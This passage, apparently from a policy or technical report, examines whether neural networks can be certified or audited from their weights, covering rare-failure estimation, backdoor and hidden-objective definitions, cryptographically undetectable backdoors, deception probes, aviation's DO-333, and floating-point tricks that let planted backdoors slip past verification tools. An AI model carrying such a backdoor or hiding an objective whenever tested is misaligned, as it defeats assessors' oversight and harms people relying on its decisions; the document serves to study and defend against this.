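This result is exact because the network has only one hidden layer. In a deeper network, the values entering the second layer no longer follow a bell curve. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, tracks their averages, their correlations and some of the ways they depart from a bell curve, and ignores the rest. Unlike range propagation, it puts no bound on the resulting error.

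### How the estimates compare with sampling

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested cumulant propagation on networks with random, untrained weights, 256 units per layer and inputs that followed a bell curve. In networks with two hidden layers, the best versions had an average squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC has not optimised it for the hardware.

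The advantage was greatest for rare events. The researchers replaced the last ReLU units with ones that output 1 if their input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so each unit's average output is the probability that its input exceeds 3. With enough computation for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of less than 30 per cent at probabilities around 1 in 570,000, and remained the best method tested down to nearly 1 in 57 million.

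Wu and colleagues also proved that the method beats sampling for sufficiently wide networks. However, the theorem covers only networks with polynomial activation functions, and it concerns the average error over randomly drawn weights. It gives no limit on the error for a particular network, which an assessor would need.

Training makes the problem much harder because it creates connections between units that the method may ignore. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks, and the largest one that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 weights. For a network with 10 weights that picks the second-largest of two numbers, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights, with far less computation than sampling needs. For a similar network with 432 weights and sequences of ten numbers, ARC could not match sampling, and it has posed this as an open challenge.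 Gross and colleagues could prove a bound for networks with 8,300 weights because their bound is allowed to fall several points short of the true value, while an estimate that competes with sampling must be much closer.

Methods that run the model still do best on trained language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways to estimate how likely a small transformer is to produce a rare output. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the output, then corrects for having favoured them. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the scores the model assigns to its possible outputs and extends it to rarer cases. Both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation.

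Sampling methods are improving too. An ordinary test may need about a million samples to estimate the probability of an event that happens once in 100,000 outputs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes using the model's internal values to identify partly written outputs that may lead to the event, and devoting more of the samples to those. An assessor with access to the model's internals could use them this way to test more efficiently, without trying to derive the probability from the weights alone.

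### Could an auditor use an estimate?

Audit evidence does not have to be conclusive, and auditors already rely on specialists' estimates after evaluating the methods and significant assumptions. An estimate computed from weights could enter a technical file on the same terms. The provider would have to call it an estimate and list the independence assumptions behind it, and could not present it as a guarantee because nothing limits its error. One ARC researcher acknowledges in the post *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that an estimator built on such assumptions "could have terrible performance".

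The assessor can test some of the assumptions. Suppose a failure requires three conditions that each hold for 1 per cent of inputs. If they are independent, a million random inputs should contain about 100 cases of each pair of conditions and about one case of all three. If one pair occurs 5,000 times, the conditions are not independent and the estimate is unreliable. If each condition held for only one input in a million, a pair would occur about once in a trillion inputs, so the assessor could not check the assumption this way.

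ARC's plans for trained networks pose another problem for audits. The estimator would receive an explanation of the network's structure, which could be as large as the network and incomprehensible to people. ARC does not require the estimator to be able to verify this explanation, and expects that verification would multiply the running time by roughly the number of weights, which is impractical for large models. The explanation would also have to come from monitoring the training process, because someone could disguise the algorithm in the finished weights. An assessor who received only the weights and an estimate would have to trust the provider's account of how it trained the model.

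Estimates for a deployed system also need data on its inputs. As the same post points out, someone has to measure, for example, how often people ask a chatbot for homework help. The assessor would need to examine the sampled data as well as the calculation.

For now, an estimate is more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If it suggests that a certain kind of failure is common, the assessor can search for an example, and a single failing input confirms that the problem exists. The assessor has no comparable way to confirm that failures are extremely rare, and should not reduce testing based on a low estimate alone.

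## Can weights show that a model has no backdoor or hidden objective?

A dishonest developer, or someone who tampers with the training data, can deliberately cause rare failures by planting a backdoor. A model might also have a hidden objective, a goal that its developers did not intend and that its behaviour in tests does not reveal. Anyone who wants to prove that a model has neither must first state that claim mathematically.

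### Turning an absence into a specification

Suppose a developer adds three ReLU units to the toy credit score. The units add 200 points at a debt of 17.37 thousand euros, and the added points fall to zero at 17.36 and 17.38. An applicant with an income of 10 and a debt of 17.36 scores 1.3, far below the cut-off of 25. If the same applicant reports ten euros more debt, the score rises to 201.3. If debts are spread evenly between 0 and 100, a test on 1,000 random applicants has about an 82 per cent chance of missing this spike.

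Some ordinary proofs would rule out the spike. The altered network breaks the rule that the score never rises with debt, and a solver trying to prove that rule could return the spike as a counterexample. But the network still satisfies the rule that the score never falls as income rises, because the spike depends only on debt. A developer who knew the assessor would check debt could plant a jump at a particular income instead.

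A general definition of a backdoor has to cover ones that nobody has thought of. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) define a backdoor by its owner's ability to use a secret key to change an input very slightly and get the opposite decision. A proof about the network cannot refer to what someone knows, so it has to make the stronger claim that no small change flips a decision, whether or not anyone knows of one. That claim needs an exception for inputs near the cut-off, where small changes can flip the decision even in a network with no backdoor.

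The table lists statements that are precise enough to prove, at least for a small network.

| Statement, for every input in the domain | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Adding one particular trigger does not change the decision | All other triggers |
| The network never gives one particular output | All other harmful outputs |
| No change below a given size flips a decision, except near the cut-off | Larger changes, and decisions that are wrong across a whole region |
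| The network's decision matches a written rule | Tasks for which nobody can write the rule |
| Signs that a test is under way do not change the output | Signs not on the list, and goals pursued in tests as well |
| An internal signal associated with deception stays below a threshold | Deception that does not produce the signal |

Matching a written rule is the most complete of these because it rules out any backdoor in the decisions, but neither lending nor open-ended conversation has such a rule.

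The last two statements are attempts to express "no hidden objective", which has no accepted definition in terms of weights. An objective may not even be a property of the function a network computes. Two networks that work differently inside can give the same output for every input, and someone might describe only one of them as pursuing a goal. An assessor concerned with harm can ignore this difference, because the two networks would behave identically. But the assessor then needs a list of harmful outputs and the situations in which they matter, and for a general language model that list has no obvious end.

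### The argument against relying on behaviour

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural testing cannot fill this gap. Tests record what a model does under test, so an assessor cannot use them to distinguish a model that hides an objective whenever it is tested from a model that has no such objective. More tests of the same kind do not help. Seth and Sankarapu limit this argument to a few kinds of claim.

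| Claim | Behavioural evidence | Evidence from inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias or robustness failures | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

The first row is reasonable for claims about average bias or robustness, but too generous for claims that cover every input, as the spike in the credit score shows. "Needed" in the last two rows means necessary but not sufficient, because Seth and Sankarapu think current methods for looking inside models are too immature to settle these claims alone.

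The argument is logically sound for any model that can recognise tests, but its legal premise is weaker. Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and conclude that many presuppose evidence that independent assessors cannot obtain. They checked only four against the primary text, and acknowledge that many of these instruments deliberately regulate the developer's process instead of requiring proof about the model. For example, a developer can comply with Article 55 of the EU AI Act without proving that a model has no backdoor or hidden objective.

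Their remedy is a voluntary pilot in which a developer backs a claim of the form "the model reliably does X in context C". In their example, the model refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. Besides the usual refusal rates, the developer supplies three kinds of evidence:

- A linear probe, which is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal values, predicts whether a prompt calls for the behaviour. It must reach an AUROC of at least 0.95 on examples kept back for the test. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.
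- An ablation result identifies components without which the model refuses much less often. The effect must be at least 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rate.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows that the internal pattern emerged during that training.

An independent verifier repeats all three inside a secure enclave, using about a day of computing on one high-end chip, and publishes the result even if the evidence fails. Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and smaller ablations feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not the full set of checks for the largest models.

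The verifier measures the probe's accuracy on a set of examples and the effect of the ablation on a set of prompts, so both results describe the model's internal values only on the inputs tested. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. When deception is rare, most of the flagged responses would be honest. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, the best of these probes would catch 99 of the 100 deceptive responses in a million and raise 9,999 false alarms. A solver could in principle prove that a probe's signal stays below a threshold for every input, but only for a far smaller network, and the proof would cover only the signal, not the deception it is meant to detect.

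The pilot also does not test the claim that motivated it, that a model has no hidden objective, because it covers only claims that a verifier can check on a set of examples. Refusing to help with weapons is a behaviour that the developer could also test directly.

Seth and Sankarapu answer several objections. One is that better tests and structured safety arguments are enough, as they are for aircraft and medical devices. They reply that engineers understand how those products fail much better than anyone understands how frontier AI fails. Another is that the real problem is lack of access, to which they respond that the access developers now grant mostly yields more behavioural evidence. A third is that it would be better to limit what a model can do, so that even a hostile one causes little damage. Seth and Sankarapu agree that this is useful, but note that it provides evidence about the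 safeguards, not the model's aims.

### What cryptography rules out

An assessor with full access to a network's weights may still be unable to find a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for networks with one hidden layer of cosine units, where the first layer's weights are random and only the output layer is trained. They assumed that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, cannot be solved efficiently even on a quantum computer. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption.

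Under that assumption, for any distribution of data, a dishonest trainer can produce a network and a secret key with two properties:

- With the key, the trainer can flip the network's decision on any input by changing about d^ε of its d entries, where ε can be any positive number. For 10,000 entries and ε = ¼, that is roughly 10 entries.
- No efficient algorithm can distinguish the network from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing, even with all the weights and the training data.

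Any efficient and sound method of proving that no small change flips a decision must almost always return "unknown" for networks of this kind, even honest ones. It can never succeed for the backdoored networks, because the property is false for them. If it succeeded for a fair share of the honest ones, an assessor could use it to tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out.

The theorem does not cover most networks in use, or networks small enough for a solver to search completely. The honest networks it does cover may not be worth certifying. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that outsiders without the key can attack these networks more effectively than the key's owner can.

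Bogdanov and colleagues extend the limit to deep networks with whole-number inputs and a fixed, random first layer that compresses them, provided that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Their backdoor lets the trainer find different inputs with almost identical outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can do this efficiently. Even someone with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the backdoored weights from honest ones. Honest networks of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs, so the backdoor only gives the trainer a way to find them.

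### Guarantees that remain possible

The same reasoning shows that a developer can still rule out some backdoors. If honestly trained networks regularly pass an efficient, sound check, a backdoor that violates the checked property cannot be undetectable, because the network containing it would fail. In the toy score, the spike creates a slope of 20,000, far above the original network's Lipschitz bound of 4.05. Once an assessor has checked that bound, the lender's rule of referring scores near the cut-off to a loan officer also protects against backdoors that rely on small changes to the input, whoever trained the network.

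A customer can also ask for a cryptographic proof that the developer ran an agreed training procedure on agreed data. The proof must cover the random numbers used in training, because the dishonest trainer in the 2022 theorem needs to manipulate only those. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and this option suits only customers who can specify the procedure.

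Processing after training can weaken a backdoor that nobody has found. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over many slightly altered copies of the input. If the lender averages each score over debts up to 1 higher or lower, the spike of 200 points becomes a bonus of about 1 point for everyone with a debt near 17.37. For any network whose outputs stay within fixed limits, smoothing guarantees similar outputs for inputs much closer together than the averaging distance. Averaging over a wider range protects against larger changes to the input but makes the score less accurate.

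However, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), an attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input, so that averaging the outputs there returns the corrupted answer. They propose querying the model at random points far from that input and combining the answers. They illustrate this with an addition program that is wrong on 15 per cent of inputs. To add 40 and 20, one picks a random number such as 13, has the program calculate 40 + 13 = 53 and 20 − 13 = 7, and then has it add 53 and 7. The chance that any of the three steps is wrong is at most 45 per cent, so the most common answer over many random picks is almost certainly 60.

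For machine learning models, the proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues require the true answers to be close to a simple function, such as a linear function or a polynomial. The proofs hold however maliciously the developer built the model. A lender would have to show from its own data that repayment is close to such a function, and if it is, training a simple model from scratch may be just as easy.

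Another reply concerns attackers who control only the training labels. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, observes that a model backdoored this way has learned from examples the rule for recognising triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the model cannot learn it either, and the attack fails. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted this pattern.

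Kaneko's result is reassuring about outsiders who poison a provider's data, but not about a dishonest provider, who can manipulate the random numbers or the weights directly. It also concerns working out the trigger rule from known triggers, and an assessor who does not know whether a backdoor exists has none.

### Language models as auditors

In November 2026, two studies tested whether language models could audit small clinical networks from their weights. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained networks to decide which radiotherapy planning requests need a physicist's attention, according to four written rules. The main networks had 433 parameters and eight inputs. For some networks, the training data hid one rule by letting it apply only when another rule also applied. Other networks had a dose threshold shifted by 3 gray,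 or a trigger that sent certain faulty requests straight to automated planning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received the rules and the weights, but no data or tools.

| Planted flaw | Found from the weights | Found with up to 150 queries | Found by testing against the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule hidden | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 |
| Threshold shifted | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Hidden trigger | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

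Approving healthy networks was harder. Of five healthy networks, including two from a pilot, the model cleared two without being forced to answer and a third only when forced, calling that verdict tentative. On the fourth it raised a false alarm, and its proposed repair made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. It never reached a verdict on the fifth. Nusrat and Nusrat consider this result more important for clinical approval than the detection rate, because an auditor must reliably recognise healthy networks to clear them for use.

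Testing against the rules took 0.4 seconds for all 21 networks in the main comparison. The healthy networks made at most three errors on 399,528 requests. The networks with a trigger made 354 to 473, even though the test left out the range in which the trigger was meant to work. This means the test caught side effects of planting the trigger, which a more careful attacker might avoid. Nusrat and Nusrat expect that a formal verifier would do better than the language model on networks this small.

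*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) separates the effect of having access to the weights from the effect of being able to run calculations. Liu and Yang trained networks with 105 to 38,401 weights on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain, and planted an unusual relationship in some of the networks. Without tools, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights, but in only four of six runs on networks with 3,457. With a tool for running calculations, it found the relationship in all 39 runs, including those on the largest networks, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted.

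Once Astra had the tool, access to the weights as well as the network's predictions made no measurable difference to how well it did. Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra identified this group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without. On an unbiased network, it raised one false alarm in six runs, during a run with the weights. A simple search program found roughly the group with understated deaths in under a second, but Liu and Yang had designed it knowing what kind of group to look for.

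These results support giving auditors the means to run many queries before pressing for access to the weights, but they do not show that queries are enough to find backdoors. The biased group made up about 4 per cent of patients and the networks had at most 20 inputs, so a systematic search would soon find the bias. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that any model can contain a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect through queries alone, assuming only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Their result does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who reads the weights.

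### The dispute over interpretability as evidence

The best argument for admitting interpretability as audit evidence is that the two models with identical test records may differ internally if one of them is hiding something, and an assessor who looks only at outputs would miss the difference. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 blind exercise in which teams searched a language model for a hidden objective that researchers had planted. Teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the training data. The comparison does not isolate the value of the tools, since access to the data differed too, but the exercise shows that outsiders with enough access can find a planted objective.

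Sceptics can answer that examining a model's internals still leaves the problem of proving an absence. A probe learns from known examples of deception, so if it detects nothing, the model may be honest or may be deceiving in a way the examples did not cover. Seth and Sankarapu also cite studies in which sparse autoencoders, a popular method for splitting a model's internal values into interpretable features, did worse than simple probes, or no better than random baselines. A provider could even train a model to produce the internal pattern that the assessor looks for.

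Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest objection to their proposal to be that it may replace one kind of weak evidence with another. They reply that no single method is decisive in their pilot, and that agreement between three methods is harder to fake. This helps only to the extent that the methods can fail independently. In the pilot, the comparison before and after training may track the same pattern that the probe uses, so a misleading probe could make both results wrong.

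The two sides disagree less about what to do now. If a probe detects signs of deception inside a model, an assessor has good reason to investigate, and further tests may confirm the problem. If the same probe finds nothing, that is much weaker evidence, and by itself it would not justify a statement in the technical file that the model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if pilots over the next two or three years showed that internal evidence is no better than good behavioural tests at separating well-behaved models from skilfully deceptive ones. To run that comparison, researchers would need models whose hidden objectives they already know, most likely because they planted them. But an objective that arose by accident might look different inside the model.

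## How does aviation give credit for formal proof?

Under the AI Act, providers must make their own case that a proof should count as evidence. Aviation settled this question for ordinary software in December 2011 with RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A*, usually called DO-333. RTCA, an American body that writes avionics standards, developed the supplement with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The supplement specifies how a proof can replace tests and what the applicant must show when it does. Regulators and industry are still working out what to require of neural networks.

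### Certifying software against objectives

DO-333 supplements DO-178C, the main standard for software on commercial aircraft. DO-178C lists objectives and lets the developer choose how to meet them. According to Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, the standard has 71 objectives, 43 of which concern verification. The number that applies depends on the software's assurance level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would not affect safety.

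The objectives cover several stages of software development. The developer turns the requirements for an aircraft system into high-level requirements for its software, and then into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from. Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into the object code that runs on the aircraft. At each stage the developer must show that the result complies with the output of the previous stage and that every part of it traces back to a requirement. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, give "the program is never in error state E1" as an example of a high-level requirement. A low-level requirement might state which outputs a particular function computes from which inputs.

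Before DO-333, developers ordinarily had to use tests to show that the object code met its requirements. They tested each requirement with normal and abnormal inputs, then measured structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests had run. If no test had run a piece of code, then a test or a requirement was missing, or the code should not have been there. Moy and Ledinot report that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. They also report that nobody attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements between the standard's previous edition in 1992 and their 2013 article.

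### What an applicant must show

Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, described the draft supplement in 2010, when they were helping to write it. An applicant who relies on a proof has to meet these conditions:

- The notation has a precise mathematical meaning, and a review confirms that the formal statement captures the original requirement.
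- The applicant justifies the claim that the method is sound.
- The applicant describes and justifies every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
- If the proof concerns the source code, the applicant verifies that the property still holds in the object code.

*FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), an informal note from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, explains that the objectives for the object code stay the same when an applicant uses formal proof. The applicant also has to meet an objective concerning the use of the formal method.

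Structural coverage measures which code the tests ran, so it cannot show whether a proof is sufficient. DO-333 replaces it with four activities.

| What could be wrong | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| A requirement has no evidence, or a proof depends on a false assumption | Proves each requirement and verifies every assumption |
| The requirements leave out a case | Shows that they specify an output for all input conditions, and input conditions for every output |
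| An output depends on an input it should not depend on | Compares the flow of data in the code with the requirements |
| The code does something that no requirement asks for | Looks for such code by review, or by an analysis other than a formal one |

Airbus used this approach before the supplement existed, on parts of the critical software of the A380, A350 and A400M. Engineers wrote the low-level requirements for each function as logical formulas and used a tool to try to prove that the code satisfied them. The proofs replaced tests of individual functions. The rules of the time did not provide for this, so Airbus needed the certification authorities to authorise it as an alternative. Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors include an Airbus engineer, report that proof took less effort overall than testing, partly because engineers can rerun the proofs automatically after a change.

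Airbus still tested the assembled software. Its high-level requirements were in ordinary language, so a tool could not prove that the software met them. Engineers also used tests to check that the functions worked together, met their time limits and behaved correctly on the hardware. Brown and colleagues write that testing "will always remain mandatory" and will be the primary means of verifying object code. Proof can replace tests for particular properties, including some properties of object code, such as a program's maximum running time.

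Proof does not always reduce testing. Engineers at Dassault experimented with proving several hundred conditions that flight control software must satisfy even when its inputs are abnormal. Engineers had previously checked these conditions by hand, because tests would have been costly and inconclusive. The proofs therefore strengthened a manual analysis, and Dassault could not calculate how much testing they saved.

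### Why neural networks do not fit

In a trained network, no individual weight has its own requirement. A machine produces the low-level design, and nobody can trace that design directly to what the aircraft needs. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from EUROCAE and the engineering standards body SAE International, identifies this as the gap in current certification. The committee behind the presentation is writing a standard for machine learning in aviation.

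Structural coverage also reveals very little about a network. Its code multiplies and adds numbers in much the same way for every input, so a single test may run nearly all of it. A backdoor would be in the weights, so full coverage of the code would not reveal it.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, began to work on this in two projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software. The projects ran from 2019 to 2021 and studied networks that guide landings and detect other aircraft. Engineers often draw ordinary software development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through verification. EASA and Daedalean proposed a W, in which the developer trains and verifies a model, then implements it on the aircraft's computer and verifies it again. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024)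 states that preserving performance guarantees in this second step is a fundamental requirement. These guarantees mostly concern accuracy on new data, but a proof about the trained weights could be lost in the same way.

In the ForMuLA project, EASA and Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. EASA reports that formal methods can help assess whether such a model is stable, robust and behaves as intended, but that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models. Maintenance staff use the network's output on the ground, so the project did not show that a proof would be enough for a network that acts in flight. Collins Aerospace (2023) presented formal methods as "anticipated means of compliance", meaning ways of meeting an objective that it expected EASA to accept.

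### Rules and standards in progress

EASA has published its expectations in a series of concept papers, which cover systems that assist people (Level 1), systems that cooperate with them (Level 2) and, most recently, advanced automation (Level 3). It already applies the first two papers to certification projects through special conditions, requirements written for products that existing rules do not cover. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project, recommends methods and tools for meeting the requirements.

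EASA's first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements mostly do not apply to aircraft directly, but the Act provides for aviation rules to take them into account. EASA says the proposal would also create a framework that other areas of aviation could use later. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

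The 2025 draft of the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard has a narrower scope. It covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in use, so further learning could not invalidate a proof about the weights. It also excludes functions that need an assurance level above C. The committee's presentation lists no exception for networks with proved properties, although Airbus used proofs for ordinary code in critical software.

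| Work | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| EASA and Daedalean projects | Finished in 2020 and 2021 |
| EASA and Collins project, ForMuLA | Finished; report dated April 2023 |
| Concept paper, Issue 2 (Levels 1 and 2) | Published in March 2024 |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 (adds Level 3) | Published in June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| NPA 2025-07 | Published in November 2025; comments closed in March 2026; EASA has yet to respond to them |
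| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft; publication planned for 31 December 2026 |

The dates for the concept papers come from two EASA (2026) documents, a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities and a call for comments. The standard is late, as the committee had aimed for June 2026. EUROCAE lists the new target on the working group's page, *WG-114*.

Developers of neural networks do not yet have an equivalent of DO-333. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives, but that there are no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use for meeting them. An applicant with a proof about a network therefore has to persuade the authority case by case, much as Airbus did before 2011.

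### A proof about braking distance

Calculating how much runway an aircraft needs to stop can take a lot of computing power, so a manufacturer might train a network to imitate the calculation. Urban, in *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, uses a toy version with 12 ReLU units to illustrate how to verify such a network. Its six inputs are weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope, each between −1 and 1. The network estimates the braking distance and compares it with a runway length of 2,500, presumably in metres. It outputs "land" if the estimate is shorter and "go around" (abandon the landing) otherwise.

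The goal is to prove that the network answers "land" for every input in this domain. Urban first passes ranges of values through the layers. One of the three units in the last hidden layer is always zero. Of the other two, A ranges from 0 to 1,054.08 and B from 0 to 191.11. The estimated distance is 2.278·A + 16.663·B, so its upper bound is 5,586. This is longer than the runway, so the method raises an alarm.

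The alarm is false, and the weights on Urban's slides are enough to show this by hand. As a solver would, we can consider two cases:

- If B is zero, the distance is at most 2.278 · 1,054.08 ≈ 2,401.
- If B is positive, tracing both units back two layers shows that the distance is at most about 1,364. A and B cannot both be large, because two of the three values that raise A lower B.

The estimate is below 2,500 in both cases, so the property holds throughout the domain.

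However, a network that estimated a distance of zero for every aircraft would also satisfy this property. The dangerous mistake is to answer "land" when the aircraft would overrun the runway. To rule that out, the specification has to limit how far the network's estimate can fall below the result of the original calculation. A talk from MathWorks, a maker of engineering software, features a Collins Aerospace method for proving such limits. The method divides the input space into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold everywhere in each one. It is meant for networks with few inputs, each with clear limits. The developer also needs to know how the original calculation behaves between the points where someone has run it.

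Even with a complete proof of this kind, the manufacturer would still have to test the original calculation against real landings, including on wet runways, and check that the sensors and the scaling of the inputs are correct. It would also have to run the network on the aircraft's computer to check that the answer arrives in time.

A precise requirement and a small network make it possible to determine whether the network meets the requirement, but it may not. In the 2026 verification competition, verifiers found violations for about a quarter of the queries on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks.

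### What carries over to other AI systems

An assessor under the AI Act could adopt the conditions in DO-333 almost unchanged. A lender that wanted to replace some tests with its monotonicity proof would have to show that the formula expresses its lending policy, that the method is sound, that incomes stay within the stated limits, and that the software in use computes the function in the proof. Assessors would also benefit from worked examples. NASA's *DO 333 case studies* gave applicants and authorities three, from a study by Boeing and Rockwell Collins.

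The condition that the requirements be complete is much harder to carry over. The lender has no rule for the correct score, so it cannot meet this condition. Under the draft that Brown and colleagues describe, a developer who cannot show that the requirements are complete has to go back to structural coverage. Structural coverage would reveal almost nothing about a neural network, so the lender needs tests on data from real borrowers to cover whatever its requirements leave out. Credit scoring has this problem even though, like braking distance, it has only a few inputs and software can keep them within limits.

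A chatbot has neither complete requirements nor such limits on its inputs. But its developer can write precise requirements for the ordinary code around the model, for example that the system never makes a payment without the customer's confirmation. Aviation's experience with proof applies most directly to that code. It gives less support for relying on proofs about the model itself, because there is still no agreement in aviation on how much credit to give such proofs, even for small networks.

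## What must be checked about the deployed system?

Under the aviation rules, an applicant who relies on a proof must justify every assumption behind it. For a neural network, these assumptions concern the computer that runs the network, the weights it has loaded, the inputs it receives and the software that acts on the outputs. If any of these assumptions is false, a correct theorem about the weights may not describe the system in use.

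### Rounding and the order of operations

Most proofs treat weights and inputs as exact real numbers. Computers usually store them in floating-point formats, which have a limited number of significant digits, and round the result of each operation. Single precision, the 32-bit format that most machine learning libraries use by default, can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but not the next one. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms:

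- 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0
- 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 = 1

Only the second result is correct. In double precision, which uses 64 bits, both are 1.

The order of additions often changes in practice because hardware splits long sums into parts that it computes at the same time. *TAO* (2025) notes that the order can even vary between runs on the same machine, depending on how the software schedules the work. An assessor usually cannot find the order in the model file. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that ONNX, a common format for exchanging networks, lacks the implementation detail needed to verify the code that will run.

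In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed how a dishonest developer could exploit this. They added units to a network that reads handwritten digits, and these units compute sums like the ones above. Because the results depend on the precision or the order of operations, the units can detect a chosen environment and make the network give wrong answers there. The altered networks were right on 98.11 per cent of test images in some environments and 0.11 per cent in others. With PyTorch on a graphics chip, one of them was right on 0.11 per cent of images when it processed them one at a time and 98.11 per cent when it processed ten at a time.

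Szász and colleagues then ran eight verification tools on these networks. Every tool missed the backdoor that depended on precision and the hardest of the three that depended on order. That order-dependent backdoor never became active in the eight environments they tried, but another environment might trigger it. The tools' bounds were correct for the exact network, but the deployed network computes a different function.

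Honestly trained networks seem much less prone to false certificates. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier that computes with exact fractions and whose code others had formally verified. On three ordinary image classifiers with pixel values between 0 and 1, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less. A search found none for changes of the size people normally certify.

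Murray then added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the next layer. The two steps almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in single precision they leave rounding errors that are large compared with the real signal. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the other two classifiers produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

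An assessor can therefore treat rounding as a small correction if they trust the developer, but otherwise they need a proof that accounts for rounding. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, warned that a verifier that models floating-point arithmetic incorrectly gives no guarantee against malicious weights.

### Proofs that include rounding

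Murray solves this by calculating how far rounding can move the outputs and subtracting that amount from the safety margin. In the toy credit score, the applicant 5 points above the cut-off had a certified radius of 1.23. If rounding could shift the comparison by half a point, the radius would shrink to 4.5/4.05 ≈ 1.11.

This allowance had little effect on five of the six models Murray tested. On the sixth, a CIFAR-10 classifier, it reduced the share of certified images by 27.2 percentage points, although using measurements from a more precise run of the network recovered much of the loss. The method certified nothing on the three altered classifiers or in half precision, a 16-bit format. Murray leaves hardware-specific code and operations that chips merge for speed to future work, so a provider who uses them needs a further argument.

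For some small networks, a provider can instead prove that no rounding occurs. In *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote the weights of small networks from plain-language specifications, without training the networks. Most of these weights are whole numbers or short binary fractions. The inputs and weights of each unit are then multiples of some smallest step. If the absolute values of the terms a unit adds never total more than 2²⁴ such steps, single precision gives the exact result regardless of the order in which the terms are added.

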